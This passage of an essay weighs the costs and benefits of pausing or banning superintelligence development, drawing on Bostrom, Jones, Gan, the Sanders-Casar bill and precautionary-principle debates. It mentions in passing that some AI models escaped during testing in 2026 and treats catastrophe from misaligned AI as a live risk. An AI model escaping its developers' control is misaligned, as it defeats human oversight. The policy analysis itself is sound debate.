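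They also point out that anyone who puts the risk near zero could be wrong. An estimate of 50% could as easily be too high as too low, so allowing for error changes it little, but it can raise a tiny estimate a lot. If you are 90% sure that the risk is one in a million but think there is a 10% chance that it is really 1%, your overall estimate should be about one in 1,000. A sceptic therefore has to be extremely confident that the risk is tiny to rule out research, but only moderately confident to rule out a ban.

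### What a pause might achieve

Economists have begun to estimate the value of a pause, though mostly by assuming how much it would reduce risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes that a 12-month pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The same proportional cut in the hazard rate would lower a 10% risk to 3.8%. That reduction is more than 200 times what a trillion-dollar pause needs to break even, so if the assumption is even roughly right, the pause is worth far more than it costs.

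The 40% figure was the AI Futures Project's judgment about a different policy, one that would require companies to make a case that their systems were safe. Gan acknowledges that applying it to a pause is a modelling assumption.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan separates the danger of having a powerful model in the world from the danger of training a stronger one. Even while it lasts, a pause removes only the second danger. Its main value is the time it gives to safety research, whose results keep protecting people after development resumes.

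In Gan's preferred schedule, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops its models at the usual pace. Gan assumes that the company's computing power quadruples every year, so if it starts development a year late, it can keep to the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving more for safety work. In one version, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI services over five years. If safety research goes as well as Gan assumes in the main scenario, the initial period can be as short as seven and a half months and the loss only 4.1%.

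These losses are surprisingly small, but they depend on how productive safety research is. To keep the monthly danger below its limit, the company has to halve it nearly six times. Each halving takes about 2.9 months of research with all its computers, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The company has up to 30 months before a rival catches up, so the plan is feasible. If safety research is only half as productive, the work takes more than 34 months, and no schedule is both safe enough and fast enough. Gan also leaves out any lives that AI would have saved during the delay, and doesn't convert the lost services and the reduced risk into a common unit, so the 13% can't be used directly in the break-even test.

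The result also depends on who pauses and how quickly AI would otherwise advance. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) compares a pause by everyone with one by the leading developer alone:

| Pause | Chance of catastrophe if AI would advance quickly (18 months) | If it would advance more slowly (36 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Everyone, for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |
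| The leader alone, for about 12 months | 29% | 49% |

The leader can't stop for longer than about a year without its rival overtaking it. Like Gan's, these percentages aren't measurements, but they show how much two people could disagree about the value of a pause while agreeing that AI is dangerous.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combined several of the costlier measures in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced later that month. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the act would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place, and companies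 would then need a charter from it to build or sell advanced AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison and calls for the United States to seek agreements against superintelligence with other countries.

Sanders defends the bill with everyday comparisons. He said that when you are racing towards a cliff, "you hit the brakes" rather than ease off the gas. In a Senate speech in early December (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*), he conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". He added that the authorities would investigate a company whose toys injured children and shut down a restaurant that made its customers sick.

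A driver who can see the cliff has no reason to keep going, and braking takes only a few seconds. The comparison assumes that the danger is real and easy to avoid, and Sanders's opponents dispute both. The restaurant is a better comparison, but it supports something milder than a permanent ban, because inspectors close the kitchen that made people ill and let it reopen when it is clean. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Casar's complaint that AI is less regulated than a food truck. That complaint likewise supports permits and inspections, and the part of the bill most like them is its charters.

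Sanders and Casar have a stronger argument that doesn't rely on analogy. Meta and OpenAI said last year that they would stop development if they couldn't make their systems safe, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors believe the recent escapes show that it is time to stop and that the companies have not kept their word. The companies could answer that their safeguards are still adequate, but they can hardly call a pause unthinkable after promising one. However, they promised to stop only until they had adequate safeguards, so their promise supports a temporary pause, not a permanent ban.

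The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) takes a similar position in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He sees arguments for a temporary pause, perhaps even one lasting several years, and wants an agency for AI, but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban.

How much people would give up under the bill also depends on what it covers. The sponsors' first summary defined superintelligence to include systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Stan reports that the bill itself uses a narrower definition, systems that beat humans at most tasks. But Reason notes that the bill also prohibits any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research, and that its sponsors have said today's models can already do that. So the bill might take away tools that people now use, whereas a voter who hears "ban superintelligence"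 probably imagines giving up something that doesn't exist yet. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against AI that repeatedly improves itself, which would target one of the main dangers while requiring people to give up less. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Sanders will try again with the full ban in January, when he will have a Senate majority behind him.

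#### When the best choice is not to build

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue on economic grounds for refusing the risk, without analogies to planes or cliffs. They imagine a benevolent planner who chooses for all humanity between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and much faster growth under AI, with some risk of extinction. They find that the planner would build the AI only if that risk were below 0.28%, and would give up at least 10% of consumption a year to avoid it.

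The planner is so cautious because extra wealth adds less to well-being as people get richer. In one version of the model, well-being is 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. Someone at 50 times that minimum has a well-being of 0.98, and infinite wealth would raise it only to 1. That person should accept at most a 2% risk of death for infinite wealth, and less if ordinary growth would bring some of the gain anyway.

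If people are less risk-averse, well-being has no upper limit and the planner may take the gamble. Growiec and Prettner think the evidence favours the more cautious version, but they warn that economists rarely apply such formulas to extinction. They also count higher consumption as the benefit, not longer life. The highest risk the planner would accept is a reason to wait until the risk falls below that level, so it supports a permanent ban only if the risk can never fall that far.

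### Precautions with dangers of their own

A smoke alarm is very unlikely to start a fire, but pausing AI development could increase the risk of an AI catastrophe by giving the lead to a less careful developer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that strong forms of the precautionary principle give no guidance in such cases. If we must avoid anything that might cause a disaster, we cannot build AI, because it might kill us. But we cannot stop building it either, because we might then lack the means to survive some other disaster, such as a pandemic.

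Sunstein's point leaves open that one choice is more dangerous than the other, so we have to compare how likely each disaster is and how much each choice would change that likelihood, as the break-even test requires. A mistake in either direction would do great damage. A pause that raised the risk of extinction by one in 3,400 would do a trillion dollars' worth of harm, on top of what the pause itself costs.

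Some critics of AI regulation make the opposite mistake. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes McGinnis, who argues against regulating AI for existential risks because its benefits are certain while there is no consensus about the danger. But households accept the certain cost of fire insurance without knowing whether they will have a fire. A lack of consensus justifies assigning the danger a lower probability, but not zero.

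According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Sunstein asks regulators dealing with catastrophic risks to choose the least costly way of reaching their goal, but doesn't require them to show first that the benefits exceed the costs. This rule favours evaluation over a pause if both would make people equally safe. It doesn't help with the harder question of how safe to be, or with a goal that only a ban could reach.

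#### The one per cent doctrine

American policy after the September 2001 attacks shows what can happen when officials skip the comparison. That November, Vice President Dick Cheney learned that Pakistani scientists might have offered to help al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Cheney said the government had to respond to even a 1% chance of this as if it were certain. Suskind called this the "one per cent doctrine" in a 2006 book.

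The government would be acting against an unlikely disaster, as a household does when it insures its home, but no household insures its home as if the disaster were certain. The family with a one-in-1,000 risk of losing $300,000 in a fire would pay at most $554 a year for cover, not the $300,000 it would pay if it treated the fire as certain.

Treating a 1% chance as a certainty makes a precaution look 100 times as valuable as it is. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, so a military response that killed 10,000 people would do far more harm than good on average. Under Cheney's rule, it would seem to save a net 90,000 lives.

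Suskind saw the same thinking behind the invasion of Iraq in 2003. It can't be the whole explanation, because officials publicly claimed to be much more than 1% sure that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The invaders found no stockpiles, and well over 100,000 people died in the war. Small probabilities still matter, including for AI. Cheney had good reason to investigate the scientists, and Price and Chappell want that kind of response to AI. The danger is in going straight from a small probability to a drastic response without asking what its downsides would be or whether it would work.

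People who call extinction an infinite loss go even further than Cheney did. If the loss is infinite, any reduction in the risk justifies any sacrifice, and a p(doom) of one in a billion supports a ban as strongly as one of 10% does. But the same reasoning would count just as strongly against the ban if there were a one-in-a-billion chance that it made extinction more likely, so it doesn't help us decide whether to have one.

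### Mistakes we can undo

Defenders of a pause can reply that a pause, unlike the invasion of a country, can be reversed. If the danger turns out to be exaggerated, governments can let development resume, but if it is real and nobody has paused, there may be no one left to correct the mistake. This is a good reason to prefer a pause when the test gives a close result, and a stronger one if people will learn something in the meantime.

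Suppose superintelligence is equally likely to be completely safe or to have a 20% chance of killing everyone, so building it now carries a 10% risk. If a year of research would show which is true, people could avoid the whole risk by waiting for the result and building it only if it is safe. If the research would show nothing, they would face the same 10% risk a year later. The benefit of being able to change our minds therefore depends on whether we would learn something that changes the decision.

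A pause is also less reversible than it seems. A country that lets a rival take the lead may never get it back.

Waiting to pause can be irreversible too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes restricting AI research and halting dangerous development for decades, and it argues against waiting until the danger is clearer. Nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous. Once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they build it, which would be more intrusive, and the spread of advanced chips makes monitoring harder every year. If this is right, a pause is less intrusive and easier to monitor the earlier it starts, but it also has to start while the evidence for it is weakest. Humanity could still reverse a halt of several decades, though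 many people who are old or ill today would not live to see it end.

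## When accepting a serious risk is the prudent choice

Refusing the risk of AI development could be a mistake for some of the people who would die during a long halt. The plane comparison doesn't cover their situation, because the passenger at the gate is already safe.

### Operations, transplants and burning buildings

Coronary bypass surgery routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. About 2% of patients die during the operation or soon afterwards, a risk airline passengers would not accept. In 1994 the cardiologist Salim Yusuf and colleagues pooled seven older trials that had randomly assigned patients to surgery or drugs. Of the patients who had the operation, 3.2% died within a month. But after five years, 10.2% of the surgery group had died, compared with 15.8% of the drug group. Patients who refused the operation because of the risk in the first month would therefore have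 been more likely to die within five years.

A bone marrow transplant from a donor is dangerous, but doctors offer it to people whose leukaemia would otherwise probably return and kill them. At a large cancer centre in Seattle, 16% of patients who had this transplant between 2003 and 2007 died within 200 days of something other than their original disease, down from 30% ten years earlier. Many patients sensibly accept these odds, even though they are worse than the one-in-ten risk in the plane comparison.

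Someone trapped by fire on the fourth floor may have to jump, although a fall from that height is fatal about half the time. If nobody can reach them in time, an even chance of surviving is much better than no chance.

These people are all in growing danger already, they stand to gain many years of life, and nothing safer will be available in time. If any one of these conditions were missing, the same choice could be foolish. A person with healthy arteries has no reason to have bypass surgery, and the person at the window should wait if the fire engine's ladder is a minute away. Leukaemia patients in 1995 could have halved the risk of a transplant by waiting ten years, but few would have lived that long.

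### How Bostrom gets to 97%

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to spread concern about superintelligence with his 2014 book on the subject. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) now argues that building it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. The condition is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die too unless medicine improves enormously. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could bring that improvement by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He answers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by saying that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies."

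The first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. If all goes well, Bostrom assumes, everyone will have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they live. That rate is about 0.07% a year, so people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

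(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below 97.1%.

That surprising figure is mostly due to the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. But even a modest gain would justify the 10% risk in the plane comparison. That risk costs people four years of life on average, so the launch raises life expectancy if survivors can expect more than about 44.4 years instead of 40. Boarding a plane gives passengers no comparable gain in life expectancy.

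People usually care less about benefits in the distant future. If each year of life counts for 3% less than the year before it, 1,400 years are worth about as much as 33 years at full value, and 40 years are worth about as much as 18. The limit then falls from 97% to 44%.

### When to operate

A patient can also postpone surgery in the hope of a better surgeon. Bostrom's next model therefore asks how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. Before the launch, everyone has a one-in-forty chance of dying each year. After a successful launch, that chance falls to 0.07%. Meanwhile safety research lowers the risk of the launch by a fixed percentage every year. Waiting is worthwhile until the remaining risk falls to

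(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105, and people should launch once the risk is below 19%. The formula gives these results for other rates of progress:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if it starts at 10% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
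|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | None | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1 year | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 8 months | 1 year |

Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, a year's delay reduces it by half a percentage point. During that year, 2.5% of people die, and they would have had an even chance of a very long life. Their loss outweighs the reduction in risk. Very fast progress also favours an early launch, because after a year or so there is hardly any risk left to remove. Long waits are best when the risk starts high and falls slowly. In this version of the model, the longest wait Bostrom reports is 58 years, for a risk that starts at 99% and falls by 0.1% a year. If each future year counts for 3% less than the one before, that wait grows to 825 years.

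The model probably exaggerates how many people die during a short wait. The world loses 170,000 people a day, or about 0.76% of its population a year, less than a third of the 2.5% that Bostrom assumes. His figure is higher because the model spreads deaths evenly over the next 40 years and beyond, giving a child the same chance of dying this year as a pensioner. With the real death rate, and a risk that falls by 10% a year, people should launch when the risk reaches about 6% rather than 19%. Someone who puts the present risk at 10% should then wait four or five years instead of launching immediately.

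#### A pause just before the end

Safety research is unlikely to advance at a steady rate. Until superintelligence exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore assumes very rapid progress for the first few weeks or months after that point, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

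On these assumptions, a pause is most valuable when the system is ready but not yet in general use, and the best length is often between a few months and a few years. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," because some versions of the model also favor speeding up the earlier stages to reach that point sooner.

A pause is more useful if developers test the system during it, since they can launch early if the results are good and hold back if they are bad. The tests in Bostrom's model are fairly crude, because a system's probability of failing one equals its actual risk. A system with a 10% risk passes nine times out of ten, and one with a 20% risk passes eight times out of ten, so the tests can hardly distinguish between the two, though they can detect a terrible system.

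This advice holds only if the system is safe to study before launch. If a superintelligence could escape during testing, as some models did in the summer of 2026, the dangerous moment would come when developers finished building it, and a pause after that would be too late.

Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work into the military. Computing power would keep improving during the pause, so development might leap ahead when it resumed. A pause that governments had promised would be short might never end. Bostrom worries less about a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a rival catches up. But the companies' leads are a few months at most, which is shorter than many of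 the pauses that come out best in the model.

### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom bases his calculations on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, extinction is terrible because eight billion people would die early, but the absence of later generations doesn't make it any worse.

Most of the criticism has concerned this assumption. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was shocked by it because Bostrom's earlier work had helped to persuade people that the far future matters enormously. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom had shown that even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey" defence, which would let him make the bold claim that humanity should hurry and, when challenged, retreat to the modest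 claim that hurrying follows from a particular moral view.

Bostrom states the restriction openly. In a note at the head of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had planned to cover future generations too but left them out for length. He also says in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The abstract and conclusion both mention the person-affecting view, but not in the sentences where he recommends the surgery analogy, so a short summary can easily leave it out. In the newsletter *Import AI 445*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, headlined his summary of the paper "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

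#### The same formula with humanity as the patient

In a simple deployment model from 2021, which Bostrom cites, the goal is to maximise the chance that humanity survives and eventually flourishes. Humanity faces a small yearly risk of extinction from causes such as engineered diseases or nuclear war until somebody builds a superintelligence, which removes that risk if it is aligned and kills everybody if it is misaligned.

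The best time to launch is again when the benefit of waiting no longer exceeds the danger. If other causes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, people should launch when the AI risk is down to about 1%. With the same rate of safety progress, Bostrom's model gives 19%. Its formula is almost identical, but it uses the death rate of individuals, which is much higher than humanity's yearly risk of extinction from other causes.

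The deployment model doesn't support a permanent ban either. If other threats to humanity never go away, humanity will die out sooner or later, so even a risky launch is eventually better than none. The model also shows why leaders who care mostly about their own survival might launch too soon. If a new safety technique cut the risk from 30% to 15%, a leader following Bostrom's formula would stop waiting, although humanity as a whole would still gain a lot from further delay.

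Most people's values probably lie somewhere between these models. Suppose we also count two future generations, each as large as the present one, whose members would live 73 years each with or without the AI. If the choice is between building superintelligence now and never building it, and it would add 20 years to the lives of people alive today, the highest acceptable risk falls from 33% to about 10%. If it would add 1,360 years, the limit falls only from 97% to 88%. So a little concern for future generations is enough to defeat the argument for accepting a serious risk when the medical gain is modest, but not when it is enormous.

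Bostrom has told critics that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is the whole truth about ethics. He treats it as one party in a kind of moral parliament and wants to know which policy it would support. He adds that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. That is true, but a government can put its present citizens first and still care whether anyone comes after them. Critics also point out that an earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to gamble humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality, in which case we might never have been born.

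### Is the cure real?

A surgeon can tell a patient how long other people lived after the same operation, but nobody has had the treatment Bostrom describes. The 1,400 years are an assumption about what medicine could achieve with superintelligence. Bostrom calls the figure conservative, since a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But the calculation leaves out the possibility that the system does what people want and still can't stop ageing, or that most people die before the treatment reaches them.

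Researchers might also find a way to slow ageing without superintelligence, either on their own or with narrower AI systems. People could then wait much longer for superintelligence without dying in the meantime. Bostrom accepts this and writes that it might make sense to launch in 50 years' time if people were confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90% within five years. In surgical terms, a drug that held the disease back would give the patient time to wait for a safer operation. Bostrom treats this possibility as a variation on the main model and doesn't estimate how likely it is, which some readers consider a serious omission.

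The model also assumes that a launch leads to either extinction or a long, healthy life. An AI catastrophe could also leave people alive but permanently powerless. Because misaligned AI might not kill everyone, Bostrom suggests that the acceptable chance of misalignment could be even higher than 97%. Several critics draw the opposite conclusion, because they think people might survive in conditions worse than death, under a cruel AI or a few humans who controlled it. A patient who feared that surgery could cause permanent agony would want better odds than one who feared only death.

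### What the patient wants

Bostrom's hypothetical patient weighs personal tolerance for risk before deciding about the operation. The planner in the calculations maximises only healthy years of life, an aim Häggström thinks few people share. If you asked people what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, he doubts they would say 95%, 20% or even 1%, and many would find the question bizarre.

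Bostrom concedes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. In a later version of his model, each extra year is therefore worth less the more years a person already has. This version also discounts the future and assumes that life after superintelligence would be twice as good. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, adding this risk aversion changes the advice from launching at once to waiting about thirteen months. The effect is small because Bostrom uses a mild form of risk aversion, based on studies of how people value extra years within ordinary lifespans. We don't know whether those results hold for lifespans of centuries.

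People also care about others, and old people may prefer to wait for the sake of their grandchildren. Bostrom replies that younger people may want to hurry for the sake of their parents, so the two wishes roughly cancel out. But this leaves out the wish that humanity continue, which many people have even if they have no children.

Häggström mainly objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, which is a weaker demand than some theories of consent make. Bostrom has answered a similar objection by separating the analysis from the decision. A patient has the final say about an operation but may still want somebody to work out the odds. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it means the surgery comparison can show only whether people would be wise to agree, which they haven't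 yet done.

### Killing 97% to save the rest

In a footnote to his paper, Bostrom writes that p(doom) could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would be expected to kill. One critic took this literally and imagined a procedure certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each. People would then have an average of 42 years left (3% of 1,400), compared with 40 without the procedure. Judged only by average years of life, the procedure would be worth carrying out, even though almost everyone would consider it a monstrous massacre.

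The critic then argued that the gamble on extinction is worse than the massacre. After the massacre, 240 million survivors could have children and rebuild, but extinction would leave nobody. If we reject the massacre, we should therefore reject the gamble.

Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise under the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. It ignores how the benefits and deaths are distributed. He also sees a moral difference between deliberately killing people and allowing a technology to develop. He adds that even if a lottery chose the victims fairly, the outcome would be extremely unequal, whereas in the AI gamble everyone lives or everyone dies.

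These differences are real, and they explain why someone might object more to the massacre. But anyone who gives this reply also concedes that raising average life expectancy doesn't make a choice right. Once we need further principles to rule out the massacre, we also have to ask what they imply about the gamble.

### Charles Jones on wealth and longer lives

The benefit to Bostrom's patient is extra years of life, but economists usually start with the wealth that AI might create. Jones (2023) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much extinction risk that wealth would justify. The answer depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

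In the first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. Using it for another year is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about six years of consumption, since economists value it at around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with further consumption, and at some point they should stop using AI.

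With logarithmic utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, people would accept a 1% yearly risk of extinction for 40 years before stopping. By then, consumption would be 55 times higher, and they would have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't start in either case.

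In Jones's second model, the danger comes all at once when people adopt the AI. The table shows the highest risk they should accept:

| Value of each doubling of consumption | 10% growth a year | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

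In the bottom two rows, well-being has a ceiling, as it does for Growiec and Prettner's cautious planner, so even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk. The benefit of a longer life has no such ceiling in the model. When AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises to more than one in four. Jones explains that extinction and ordinary mortality are "in the same units", since both are chances of dying.

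The comparison with surgery holds only if AI saves lives. If AI mainly makes people richer, it is more like cosmetic surgery with a 10% death rate, which a sensible patient would refuse.

In Jones's model, giving future generations more weight lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving them more weight can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. This result assumes that people must adopt the AI now or never get its medical benefits. If they could get the same medicine fifty years later at a much lower risk, nearly all of those future generations would still benefit.

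Jones says that the model leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024) summarises and extends the model in *‘The AI Dilemma’*. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that a pause is best in some cases. Jones also admits that, in the model, a 10% chance of extinction is equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and accounting for that would lower every figure in the table.

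### The Faust parameter

In February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?* as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. The name comes from the legend of Faust, who trades his soul for knowledge. Aaronson wrote that his own parameter "might be as high as 0.02".

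Some readers took this figure to be Aaronson's p(doom). In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that the two were different, but put p(doom) at about 2% as well, meaning the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. Aaronson thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured continuing with "extreme caution". In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson described the p(doom) figure as a geometric average of the 50% that worried friends might consider sane and the 0.1% that other friends might.

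The numbers matched by coincidence, but people often confuse p(doom) with the Faust parameter. P(doom) is a belief about the world, while the Faust parameter is a preference about how much risk to accept. Someone who wants AI development to continue may think the danger is small or may be willing to accept a large one. Two people who both put the risk at 5% will disagree about whether to go ahead if one would accept at most 1% and the other up to 20%.

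A Faust parameter also depends on what the person is offered. Aaronson's was the risk he would accept in exchange for knowledge, and someone with a fatal illness might accept a much higher risk for a cure. The 97% in Bostrom's first calculation is, in effect, the Faust parameter of someone who cares only about the average number of years that living people have left and expects that average to rise by 1,360 years.

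### When AI is like the plane and when it is like the operation

The surgery comparison fits better when AI offers large gains in health and lifespan that people can't get more safely in their lifetimes, and when waiting would do little to reduce the danger. If the gains are mainly in wealth and convenience, or if narrower AI systems could provide the same medicine, people lose less by refusing and the plane comparison fits better.

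When safety research is making good progress, the best comparison may be an operation that the patient needs but can postpone. Even when surgeons recommend an operation, they often delay it for a few months so that the patient can stop smoking or get fitter. Similarly, people who agree that humanity should eventually build superintelligence can still disagree by decades about when.

The surgery comparison also depends on who the patient is, because every living person has a fatal condition but humanity as a whole doesn't seem to. For humanity, a launch with a 10% risk is like a dangerous operation on someone in reasonable health, which would make sense only if that person faced some other serious danger. Bostrom thinks humanity does, because technologies other than AI are also becoming more dangerous. The comparison would fit humanity if those dangers were large and only superintelligence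 could reduce them.

Bostrom recognises that even among living people, those who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Suppose the risk from AI falls by 10% a year. By his formula, an 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying within the year should want to launch once the risk is below about 48%. A healthy 30-year-old, whose chance of dying is nearer 0.1%, should prefer to wait another year as long as the risk is above about 0.3%. The 85-year-old is in much the same position as the heart patient, while the 30-year-old is more like the passenger, who can stay at home and take a later flight. But superintelligence would arrive for both of them on the same day, so a launch date that suited one would be much too late or much too early for the other.
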